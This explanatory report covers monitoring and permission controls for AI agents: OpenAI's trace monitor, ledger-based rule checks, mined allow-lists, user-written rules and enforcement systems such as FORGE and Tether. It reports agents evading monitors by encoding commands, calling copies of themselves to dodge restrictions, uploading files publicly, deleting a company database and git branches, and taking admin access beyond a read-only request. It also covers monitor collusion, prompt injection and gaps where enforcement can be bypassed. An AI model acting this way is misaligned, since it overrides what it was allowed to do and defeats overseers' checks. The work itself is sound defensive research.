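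Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, and none led to an alert of the highest severity. At about seven moderate alerts a day, people can read each one properly. The monitor found agents encoding commands to evade other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no sabotage and no sign of agents pursuing goals beyond the task.

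A short queue could mean that serious misbehaviour was rare, or that the monitor missed much of it. OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged everything the employees reported, along with cases they hadn't. This shows that it was at least as good as relying on staff to report problems.

The comparison can't show the monitor's false-negative rate, because nobody knows how many cases escaped both the monitor and the employees. Suppose agents misbehaved in 200 runs, obviously in 50 and subtly in 150, and employees reported 20 of the obvious cases. A monitor that caught all the obvious cases and 50 of the subtle ones would find all 20 reported cases and 80 others, but still miss half of the 200. Finding every reported case would imply a low miss rate only if employees noticed a representative sample of misbehaviour, and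 they are more likely to notice obvious cases.

OpenAI could learn more by planting known harmful runs and counting how many the monitor catches. Reading a random sample of unflagged traces is less practical, since the sample would rarely include a rare event. When a reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against evasion, the researcher presenting the work replied that a model would first have to devise the evasion, and that its written reasoning would currently tend to reveal the plan. The researcher also said that having OpenAI's own testers attack the monitor was a high priority. The reply is reasonable for current models, but it assumes the monitor would detect the plan, which is what a test would need to show.

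Another reader objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, and that if the model began to scheme, it might not report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it, but thought it best to rely mainly on the most capable models for now. In practice, several monitors, including older models, examined each trace. The researcher added that most of the misbehaviour they saw came from an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it.

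An agent focused entirely on its own task has little reason to protect another agent, so the reply mostly answers the worry about collusion as things stood in March. It is weaker against shared blind spots. Two models with similar training may both treat a forbidden workaround as sensible problem-solving, in which case the monitor will not raise an alert, even with no intent to deceive. Older models from the same company may share some of these blind spots, while a monitor from another developer would probably share fewer.

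The 99.9% figure covered internal coding, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research evaluations, where OpenAI had concentrated less of its monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI extended the monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own claim, made in hindsight, and a page would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which the staff on call on 27 June chose not to do.

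### Reviewing a run or halting it

Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in about nine seconds. Reviewers who start after an action can still limit the harm, for example by revoking a stolen key or restoring a backup. To prevent the action, a monitor must be able to halt the run. OpenAI later built a monitor for long runs that can pause a session and alert the user.

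The power to halt an agent makes false alarms more disruptive. A false alarm about a finished run takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but wrongly halting a live run also stops the user's work and may leave something half done, such as a database with only some of its records moved to a new format. In the example of a million actions a day, halting the agent at every alert would interrupt harmless work about 4,000 times. A company might therefore let the monitor halt only deletions and payments, and send the remaining alerts to reviewers.

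Reviewers who wait until the run ends can also see the complete trace. Reading 956 passwords is much harder to explain as part of the job than reading one. A monitor can follow the trace during the run, but by the time the pattern is clear, some of the harm has happened.

### Checking old traces against new rules

Stored traces also let an organisation apply rules that didn't exist when the agents ran. For example, a company that discovers an agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger may want to know whether any earlier agent emailed an address that the user never mentioned. Normally a model would have to reread every stored trace for each new rule.

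*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar et al., 2026) tested a cheaper method. A "writer" model reads each trace once, before anyone has chosen a rule, and writes a ledger. The ledger is a short factual account of the agent's actions, with recipients, amounts and outcomes but no judgements. Later, a "reader" model receives one rule and the ledger, but not the original trace. It decides whether the agent broke the rule and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

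The researchers used 900 traces from three existing tests of agents. In one, SHADE-Arena, half of the 300 selected traces show an agent completing a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The other two tests involve customer service for airlines, shops and a telephone company. Scripts determined the correct answers from the tool results, so the main findings don't depend on a model's labels. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a rule-breaking trace gets a higher suspicion score than one that follows the rule. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect reader scores 1.

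A small model with 12 billion parameters did at least as well with ledgers as with full traces on all eight sets of rules, and significantly better on four. On SHADE-Arena rules that require combining several facts, the small model with ledgers also beat a 31-billion-parameter model with full traces.

| SHADE-Arena rule | Ledger, 12B model | Full trace, 12B model | Full trace, 31B model |
|---|---|---|---|
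| No external email to an address the user didn't mention | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| No email to any recipient the user didn't mention | 0.840 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| No address in a spreadsheet that the user didn't mention | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| No payments totalling more than $100 | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

Most of the ledger's advantage over the full trace comes from one rule, about unmentioned recipients. Much of it may also come from setting out the relevant actions clearly, because the two methods did not differ significantly when the small model listed those actions before judging a full trace. But judging a full trace required the model to process about 30,000 tokens (fragments of text) for each rule, compared with 2,100 for a ledger.

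Eight separate checks of a SHADE-Arena trace took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading the trace each time. A single check took slightly more tokens with a ledger, so the method saves tokens only from the second rule onwards. The saving disappears if a company has all its rules ready at once. When the researchers put ten rules into one request, rereading took about as many tokens as using the ledger and was similarly accurate.

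Ledgers fail when the writer leaves out details needed to apply a later rule. In one example, a ledger with fixed headings reduced ten purchases to one line and omitted the amount needed to check a spending rule. Ledgers in ordinary prose kept more of these details, but still recorded the recipient, amount or file alongside the action only 71% of the time. On traces of agents operating computers, where the evidence was often in long files and command outputs, the prose ledger scored 0.770 and the full trace 0.896. Ledgers also did worse on rules about the content of messages, and they sometimes didn't record whether the user or the agent had acted. The researchers did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

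The base-rate problem applies here too. At a false-positive rate of 10% or less, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the combined rules, while the small model caught 6% from full traces and the larger one 45%. In an archive of 100,000 traces with 100 violations, the ledger reader would flag 60 of the violations along with as many as 10,000 false alarms. A search like this can narrow down which traces to open, but it can't establish what any one agent did.

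Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the raw traces and have a person read them before any decision with serious consequences. That conflicts with deleting logs quickly to protect privacy. Keeping only the ledgers wouldn't resolve the conflict, because they also contain names, addresses and payments.

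## Deriving allow-lists and permission rules from recorded behaviour

Permission rules can also be derived from stored traces. An allow-list names the actions an agent may take, and the software refuses everything else or sends it for approval. Writing one by hand requires predicting every action the agent will need, which is hard when the agent chooses its own steps. In policy mining, software instead reads the record of what people or programs did and drafts rules that would have permitted those actions.

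### Origins in access control

Many organisations keep a list, for each file or system, of the people who may use it, and these lists can become too long to check. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces them with rules about characteristics, such as "science faculty may borrow journals during opening hours". Policy mining, which derives such rules from existing lists, is older than AI agents. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) credits Xu and Stoller (2014) with one of the first algorithms for it.

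The miner receives a set of users, a set of objects, the attributes of both, and a set A of permitted requests. It looks for the smallest set of rules that permits exactly the requests in A. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and practical miners return a rule set that is small but may not be the smallest.

Permitting exactly the requests on a list makes sense if the list is a complete record of who may do what. A log is incomplete because it contains only the requests that somebody happened to make. Rules mined from a log therefore have to permit some requests that nobody has made yet, and the log alone isn't enough to determine which ones. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this harder case.

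System administrators have used simpler tools of this kind for years. On Linux, audit2allow drafts permission rules from the log of operations that the SELinux security system refused. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer drafts permissions for a cloud account from the account's recorded activity. An administrator should read either tool's draft before using it. If the SELinux log includes an intruder's failed attempts, for example, audit2allow will draft rules that permit those operations.

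### From six payments to a rule

Suppose a firm wants to mine rules for an agent that pays its suppliers. It first collects traces, in this case from six runs. It then labels or removes any bad runs, which here means run 6, because someone has noticed that its invoice was forged.

| Run | Payee | Amount | Source of the account number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hartley Paper | $120 | Supplier register | Legitimate |
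| 2 | Hartley Paper | $95 | Supplier register | Legitimate |
| 3 | Moss Cleaning | $300 | Supplier register | Legitimate |
| 4 | Moss Cleaning | $300 | Supplier register | Legitimate |
| 5 | Dunn Freight | $480 | Emailed invoice | Legitimate |
| 6 | "Hartley Paper" | $460 | Emailed invoice | Fraud |

The third step is to generalise from individual calls to rules. The firm could permit only the combinations of payee and amount in the five legitimate runs, or it could permit any payment up to $500. It could also permit payments up to $500 to accounts in the supplier register and send the rest to a person.

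| Rule | Hartley's next bill, $130 | Dunn's bill, $480 | Forged invoice, $460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only payees and amounts already seen | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
| Any payment up to $500 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Up to $500 to a registered account, otherwise ask | Allows | Asks | Asks |

The first rule is too narrow, because it blocks an ordinary bill from a known supplier. The second is too broad, because it allows payment to the forger. The last rule handles both cases but interrupts someone over Dunn's genuine bill. To separate that bill from the forged one, the miner would need another fact, such as whether the account number on an invoice matches the supplier's entry in the register.

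In the fourth step, the firm tests the rules on runs that it didn't use to draft them. The narrow rule handles the original log perfectly, permitting all five legitimate payments and refusing the forged one, so the firm can discover that it is useless only by testing it on new payments.

A person then reviews the rules and might notice that the $500 limit comes from the largest payment in a short log rather than from the firm's spending policy. Finally, the firm deploys the rules, perhaps starting with a trial in which the software only records what it would have blocked.

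An allow-list sometimes can't separate legitimate actions from attacks. *Agent-Sentry* describes an office agent whose user sometimes asks it to email a woman called Lily. In other runs, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells the agent to email Lily an attacker's message. Allowing her address lets the attack succeed, but leaving it off the list also blocks the legitimate emails. The rule has to depend on where the address came from and whether the user asked for an email.

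### Actions missing from the log

If a legitimate action is needed in a share p of sessions, and sessions are independent, the action will be missing from a log of n sessions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An action needed in 1% of sessions has about a 37% chance of being missing from a log of 100 sessions and about a 5% chance of being missing from a log of 300. For an action needed in 0.1% of sessions, the chance is about 74% with 300 sessions, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000.

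Agents may need many rare actions. If there are 20 such actions, each needed in 1% of sessions and independent of the others, a log of 300 sessions has a 63% chance of missing at least one. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day with an allow-list built from that log would block about 100 legitimate sessions a day for each missing action.

These figures are optimistic because they depend on future sessions resembling past ones. A log that covers January to March won't include work on the year-end accounts, however many sessions it records. Some rare actions are also urgent, such as restoring a backup or revoking a stolen key.

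Harmful actions and some legitimate ones are both rare, so an action's absence from the log does little to show whether it is harmful. Refusing all unfamiliar actions blocks legitimate work, and sending them all to a person gives that person more to review. Some systems use a language model to decide, which brings back the errors that fixed rules were meant to avoid.

### What the agent did and what it should have done

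The main objection to policy mining is that a log shows what an agent did, not what it should have done. If an agent habitually reads a whole mailbox to find one message, a miner will treat that as normal.

Keeping only the successful runs doesn't solve this. Anthropic describes a case where someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action. If the action had gone through, the user could have read the bills, and the run would probably have looked like a success.

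*Agent-Sentry* has this weakness in its labels. It counts a trace as benign if nothing the agent could read contained a planted instruction, which suits its purpose of stopping attackers from redirecting an agent. But no attacker caused the deletion of the shared git branches, so that trace would count as an example of good behaviour.

Miners can use evidence from outside the log. People can label recorded actions as wrong, but only when somebody noticed the failure. Tool specifications help with harm that hasn't happened yet. If a specification states that a tool sends money to outside accounts, the miner can restrict the tool even when every recorded payment was legitimate. However, the specification doesn't show whether the current task requires a payment.

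Comparing the user's request for read-only access with the administrator role immediately reveals the mismatch. The comparison is much less useful when the request is vague, such as "clean up old branches".

Human reviewers can add facts that no trace contains, such as a spending policy or a promise to a customer, but they need rules they can read. One version of Agent-Sentry uses a classifier made of 100 decision trees, which an administrator can't check line by line as they could a list of permitted payees.

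### Three systems that learn from traces

Agent-Sentry, ActGov and VEPA combine these kinds of evidence differently. They also give language models different jobs.

*Agent-Sentry* learns from labelled traces that include the source of each argument. One version trains decision trees on 17 features of each call, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted content. The other uses eleven hand-written tests, and a program searches for combinations of their results that occur only in harmless calls or only in attacks. Both versions classify each new call as allow, block or unsure.

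When a call is uncertain, the software checks it against an allow-list of recipients, accounts, files and similar values from past harmless runs. The software permits the call if these values are on the list and came from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining calls by comparing each with the user's request.

Two design choices leave gaps. The agent's own model reports where each argument came from, and although the software checks some of these reports against the source text, an attacker who influences the model could still mislead the software. In the version with hand-written tests, a call that matches none of the mined combinations goes ahead without further checks, which allows new kinds of legitimate work but also any attack that produces a new combination.

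The researchers tested Agent-Sentry on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two public collections of tasks that include instructions planted to redirect an agent. The paper's abstract reports that it blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, but the researchers fitted and tested the rules behind those figures on the same traces, which is how the narrow payment rule got its perfect score. On traces held back from fitting, the version with hand-written tests blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs. The decision trees blocked 91.2% of attacks and allowed only 69.1% of harmless runs, partly because they had few examples. For a shopping agent with 11 harmless traces, they allowed 36% of harmless runs.

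The decision trees did much better on a larger collection of 5,380 traces that the researchers built, blocking 96.8% of attacks and allowing 96.4% of harmless runs. But when trained on that collection and tested on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, they allowed 64.4% of harmless runs, so more data helped only when the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

It is also unclear how much accuracy the mined rules add. On the larger collection, the language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, about as good as the full system. The mined rules do save time, cutting the average delay from 2.4 to 0.07 seconds per run. They also make the system less dependent on how the model's prompt is worded. With a less carefully tuned prompt, the model alone blocked 75.5% of attacks and allowed 82.0% of harmless runs.

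In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have a language model draft the rules but not make the final decisions. The model works from tool specifications, traces of harmless tasks, and attacks that got past earlier drafts. The harmless traces reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing ones. The published instructions let the model use attacks only to restrict what agents can do, not to justify new permissions, and forbid it from writing exceptions for individual test cases.

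ActGov's rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call, such as whether it sends data outside and whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Because these facts have a limited number of possible values, a program called a solver can search every combination for one that the rules permit but that violates a safety requirement people wrote in advance. If it finds one, the drafting model revises the rules. Otherwise, they go to an administrator for review.

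This proof covers only the listed facts and requirements. When the agent runs, a language model still has to fill in some of the facts. If it wrongly records that an account number came from the user, the verified rules may permit a fraudulent payment.

On AgentDyn, attacks on four undefended agent models succeeded in 3.6% to 11.1% of attempts, and ActGov cut this to at most 0.7%. Its effect on task completion in the absence of attacks varied by model. One model completed 66.7% of its tasks with or without ActGov, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded with ActGov, and task completion fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

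ActGov's rules worked badly on unfamiliar tasks. With rules built for AgentDojo, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 10% of AgentDyn tasks. No attacks succeeded, mostly because the agent could do very little. This is an extreme form of the rare-action problem, since nearly everything the agent needed to do was missing from the traces used to build the rules.

ActGov's main results also depended on people reviewing the rules and researchers adjusting the drafting model's instructions along the way. When the researchers automated the whole process, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks under the best drafting model's rules when no attack was present, compared with 60.0% in the main test. The automated runs also had less data, fewer rounds of revision and a different drafting model, so the gap doesn't measure the value of human review alone.

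*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) focuses on revising rules as labelled feedback arrives. Each rule is a readable condition, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation". A language model proposes additions, deletions and rewrites. A conventional program rejects any version of the rule set in which two rules lead to opposite decisions on the same event. It then scores the remaining versions by how many past mistakes they fix and how many correct decisions they overturn.

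A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough evidence supports it. If s labelled cases agree with the rule and c contradict it, VEPA estimates the rule's error rate q as

q ~ Beta(α₀ + c, β₀ + s)

The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, and α₀ and β₀ set the starting assumption. VEPA activates the rule only if a cautious upper estimate of q is below a chosen limit, and deactivates it if later cases raise the estimate above that limit.

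For example, suppose α₀ and β₀ are both 1, so that every error rate is equally likely at first, and VEPA requires 95% confidence that a rule is wrong at most 10% of the time. A rule that no case contradicts needs 28 supporting cases. If the relevant action occurs in 1% of sessions, collecting them takes about 2,800 sessions. The threshold prevents rules based on too few cases, but rules for rare actions take the longest to activate. When no active rule applies, VEPA leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a language model.

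By the end of three tests, VEPA's active rules covered between 80% and 89% of events. The researchers measured its decisions by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. On the covered events, VEPA scored 0.81 on one test, 0.02 above the best alternative, and 0.76 on another, 0.09 above the best alternative. On a stream that mixed all three tests, it scored 0.86, and removing the program that checks the rules lowered this by 0.13.

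VEPA still scored 0.81 when the researchers reversed 10% of the feedback labels at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many cases. But if reviewers all misjudge the same kind of action, their labels will consistently support a bad rule, and the evidence threshold won't stop it.

| | Agent-Sentry | ActGov | VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Labelled traces with the source of each argument | Tool specifications, harmless traces, successful attacks | Labelled feedback during use |
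| Role of the language model | Reports sources; judges unclear calls | Drafts rules; fills in some facts about each call | Proposes rule changes; converts events into fixed fields |
| Verification | Tests on held-out traces | Solver, then an administrator | Check for conflicting rules, then an evidence threshold |
| Attacks | Blocked 93.2% | Success fell from 8.6% to 0.7% | No separate figure |
| Legitimate work | Allowed 87.1% of harmless runs | Task completion fell from 76.7% to 60.0% | No separate figure |

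The Agent-Sentry figures are for hand-written tests on held-out traces, and the ActGov figures are for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentDyn. ActGov prevented roughly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the agent completed 78% as many tasks as it did without protection. This result measures something different from Agent-Sentry's, though the figures look close. Agent-Sentry's researchers replayed finished traces and counted those the software would have let through, while Zhang and colleagues ran live agents and counted completed tasks. An F1 score can't be converted into either measure.

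The attack results for Agent-Sentry and ActGov also cover only planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about agents that exceed their task without an attacker, as in the branch deletion and probably the PocketOS deletion. VEPA's tests cover a wider range of harm, including unsafe changes to systems, but it doesn't report separate scores for each kind.

### How reliable language models are as policy miners

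ActGov and VEPA check a language model's draft before using it. More and Sural tested how well models do without such checks. They invented sets of access rules, used them to decide which people could open which files, then gave models the decisions and asked for rules that would reproduce them. Because they knew the original rules, they could count every error.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on tables of 225 decisions. The researchers then tried larger tables, with about 10% of requests permitted and 20 original rules. The scores below are F1 scores for the permitted requests when the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step.

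| Access decisions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 3,000 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

At 4,000 decisions, the original rules allowed only 23% of the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules permitted. About 400 requests should have been permitted, but Gemini's rules would have wrongly permitted more than 1,000 others. Their 67% accuracy makes them look better than they were, because a policy that refused every request would have been about 90% accurate.

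Some of the swings may be chance, because the paper reports only one score for each size. The researchers also reran prompts that gave poor results and kept the better answer, so a company that ran each prompt once might do worse. These models are now old, and newer ones may handle larger tables. But a model can still produce perfect rules for one table and dangerous ones for the next, and an administrator who doesn't already know the right rules can't easily tell them apart.

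In 2026 the choice of model still made a large difference to ActGov, but the rules erred by being too strict rather than too permissive. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the same data and instructions. The agent completed 53.3% of tasks without an attack under the best model's rules, and about 30% under the other two models' rules. Attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time under all three. The solver probably explains much of this pattern, because it searches for harmful actions that the rules would permit. Only the sample of harmless traces can expose rules that block legitimate work.

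More and Sural suggest instead that a conventional mining algorithm first produce rules that match the data exactly, which a language model would then merge and simplify. A checking program could compare the result with the original decisions. This should catch the kind of failure More and Sural observed, if the original decisions were right.

### Rules that people write themselves

People can also write rules from their own sense of what an agent needs. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules are extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which permits anything run through Python. A Python program can delete or upload files, so such a rule permits almost everything.

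Anthropic's post doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has one that permits any code. In the second, about half of them do, or roughly 24% of all active users.

The payment example suggests that people write such rules because permission to run one named script doesn't cover the next one, while permission to run Python covers them all. Auto mode ignores allow rules this broad and uses its classifier to check the commands instead. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

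Technical rules may be a poor way for most people to express what they want. Yan (2026) tested plain-language rules in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

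One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

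| | Approved each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules led to fewer interruptions but didn't reliably save time.

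The rules themselves did little harm, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to decide each time. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Choosing "never" there would have blocked all the overreach and none of the necessary actions, though they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

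These participants' high approval rate is harder to explain. When asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. "Never" rules could explain part of the gap, because they removed some actions that people would have refused. But they can't explain all of it, because 60% of overreach still went ahead when all the automatic decisions are included. Perhaps having written rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control. Yan's experiment doesn't show whether this happened, because the three designs differed in several ways.

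The simulation had no real stakes, and participants may have welcomed some of the actions Yan counted as overreach. For example, more than 80% in every group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, though the original sample gave a similar result.

A real product would also have to match each tool to the right category. Yan tested a language model on this separately. In a simulation of "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

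Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. If someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose allowing messages to that person and continue to ask about new recipients. This would be policy mining with the user's approvals as labels. But participants who had written rules approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Software that learned from those approvals would have proposed allowing much of that overreach permanently.

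## Enforcing rules while the agent runs

A permission rule works only at an enforcement point, where software outside the model receives each tool call before it runs and decides whether to allow it, deny it or refer it to a person.

Yan, whose experiment tested plain-language rules, also built a proxy that can enforce them. The proxy is a program that runs between the agent and the server that provides its tools. When the agent first lists the tools, a language model labels each one by its likely consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. When the agent later calls a tool, the proxy applies the user's rules for those labels. If several rules match, it applies the strictest, and if a label is missing or uncertain, it asks the user. The labels describe tools rather than individual calls, so the proxy treats a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment alike.

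An enforcement point can also sit inside the harness, as Claude Code's permission rules do, or in the operating system's kernel. The agent must not be able to change the settings of any enforcement point. By default, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code blocks the agent's attempts to edit its own permissions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's files can't switch a session into auto mode either, so whoever supplied the code can't decide how closely the software checks it.

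### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that a system must check every access to every object, a principle they called complete mediation. The principle also covers start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers tend to forget about checks. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since then.

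The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database through a connection unrelated to its task. A control that checked only the tools meant for the task would never have received that request, however good its rules were.

Checking every action still doesn't make every rule enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a single run and stopping it can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite step and can't be repaired afterwards. Such a monitor can enforce "Never email a confidential file outside the company" by stopping the run just before the email goes out. It can't enforce "Answer every complaint eventually", because the agent might always answer later, so there is no step at which it has definitely failed, and blocking its actions can't make it write the reply.

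In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) note that monitors of this kind also can't precisely enforce rules that compare several runs. For example, a company might require its hiring agent to treat equally qualified candidates alike, but one candidate's rejection doesn't show whether the agent would have accepted another with the same qualifications.

### A rule that needs memory

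Suppose a company forbids an agent from sending external email after reading a confidential file. A precise version of this rule might block an email if its recipient is outside the company and the agent has read a confidential file earlier in the run.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier step | Reads the public price list | Reads the confidential payroll file |
| Proposed action | Email to a supplier | Email to the same supplier |
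| Correct decision | Allow | Deny |

The proposed tool call could be identical in both runs. A check that examines only that call has to treat both runs the same way, so it either blocks a harmless email or permits a forbidden one.

The simplest memory that solves this is a flag that the software sets when the agent opens a confidential file. But an agent that reads the payroll file in the morning then can't email a supplier about paper that afternoon. A more precise rule would block the email only if the payroll file might have influenced it.

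### Following causes through a run

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that enforces rules of this kind. FORGE records a run as a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the agent tries to send an email, FORGE suspends the call, waits until the graph is up to date, and follows the links backwards from the email.

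The company's rule then takes three lines:

- An event carries confidential data if it is a read of a confidential file.
- An event also carries confidential data if it depends on another event that does.
- Deny an external email that carries confidential data.

The second line applies to its own results, so it can follow a chain of any length. If one agent reads the payroll file, a second summarises it and a third tries to email the summary, the rule still blocks the email. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a query language in which such a check always finishes and gives a single answer. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, FORGE denies the action.

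The graph includes too many links by design, because FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on the whole conversation the model received. For a single agent with one long conversation, the graph therefore gives much the same result as the simple flag. It is more useful when several agents share the work, because an agent that never received anything from the payroll file can still write to suppliers.

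Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks with planted instructions. They ran five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Additional protection | Attacks that took effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
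| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks which tools the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, checking each action and the sources of its arguments | 0.2% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, refusing consequential actions after any untrusted content | 0.3% | 33.2% |

FORGE stopped nearly all the attacks, but even with its better set of rules, the agent failed to complete about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. A tool filter, which picks the agent's tools in advance, prevented most attacks and lost about half as many tasks. Suppose a company's agents face 10 attacks for every 1,000 harmless tasks. Moving from the tool filter to the better FORGE rules would prevent about 0.3 attacks and lose 109 tasks, so it would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did as much harm as nearly 400 unfinished tasks. An attack that empties a bank account might do that much harm, but one that adds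 a false calendar entry wouldn't.

Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. In simulated customer service for an airline, FORGE enforced the airline's own rules on cancellations, baggage and payments. The average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because agents often corrected their mistakes after a refusal. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. In a similar test for a shop, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

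The check typically took less than a millisecond, and most of the delay came from what the agent did after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.9 seconds without FORGE, 7.7 seconds with the better rules and 10.2 seconds with the stricter ones.

FORGE's guarantee that an agent follows the rules holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are correct. FORGE attaches to the parts of agent frameworks that call tools and to common web libraries, so it doesn't check actions that use neither. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent's final reply to the user didn't pass through FORGE, and the attacks that still took effect worked through that reply. The guarantee also covers only the rules as written in Datalog, so if a model omits a clause when translating a company's written policy, FORGE won't enforce that clause.

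### Following data through shell commands

An enforcement point can often use the arguments of an email tool call to predict what the call will do. A shell command such as `python setup.py` doesn't show what it will do, and running it would reveal its effects only after they had happened.

Tether solves this by running the command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It then translates the record into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one", and checks them against the rules. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the file changes and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

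To remember earlier steps, Tether gives every file a label, such as public, internal, sensitive or secret. The agent also has a label, T, for the most confidential material it has read. The labels change as follows, where "max" means the more confidential of two labels:

- Reading file r: T becomes max(T, label of r).
- Writing to file r: the label of r becomes max(label of r, T).
- Copying file r to file d: d takes the label of r, or that of d's folder if it is more confidential.

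Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a public status report, copies a sensitive list of servers over the report, and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and the copy, but the report now has the label "sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload even though the command is the same. The copy doesn't change T, because the list went from one file to another without the model reading it. The agent can therefore still upload other public files.

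Tether's rules are written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved seven guarantees about them, including that no permitted sequence of actions, however long, can send secret data off the machine. The proofs apply only if Tether translates each command correctly. To test whether it does, the researchers had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps it found.

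They then replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Zero misses in 344 attacks suggests that the true miss rate for attacks of this kind is probably below 1%.

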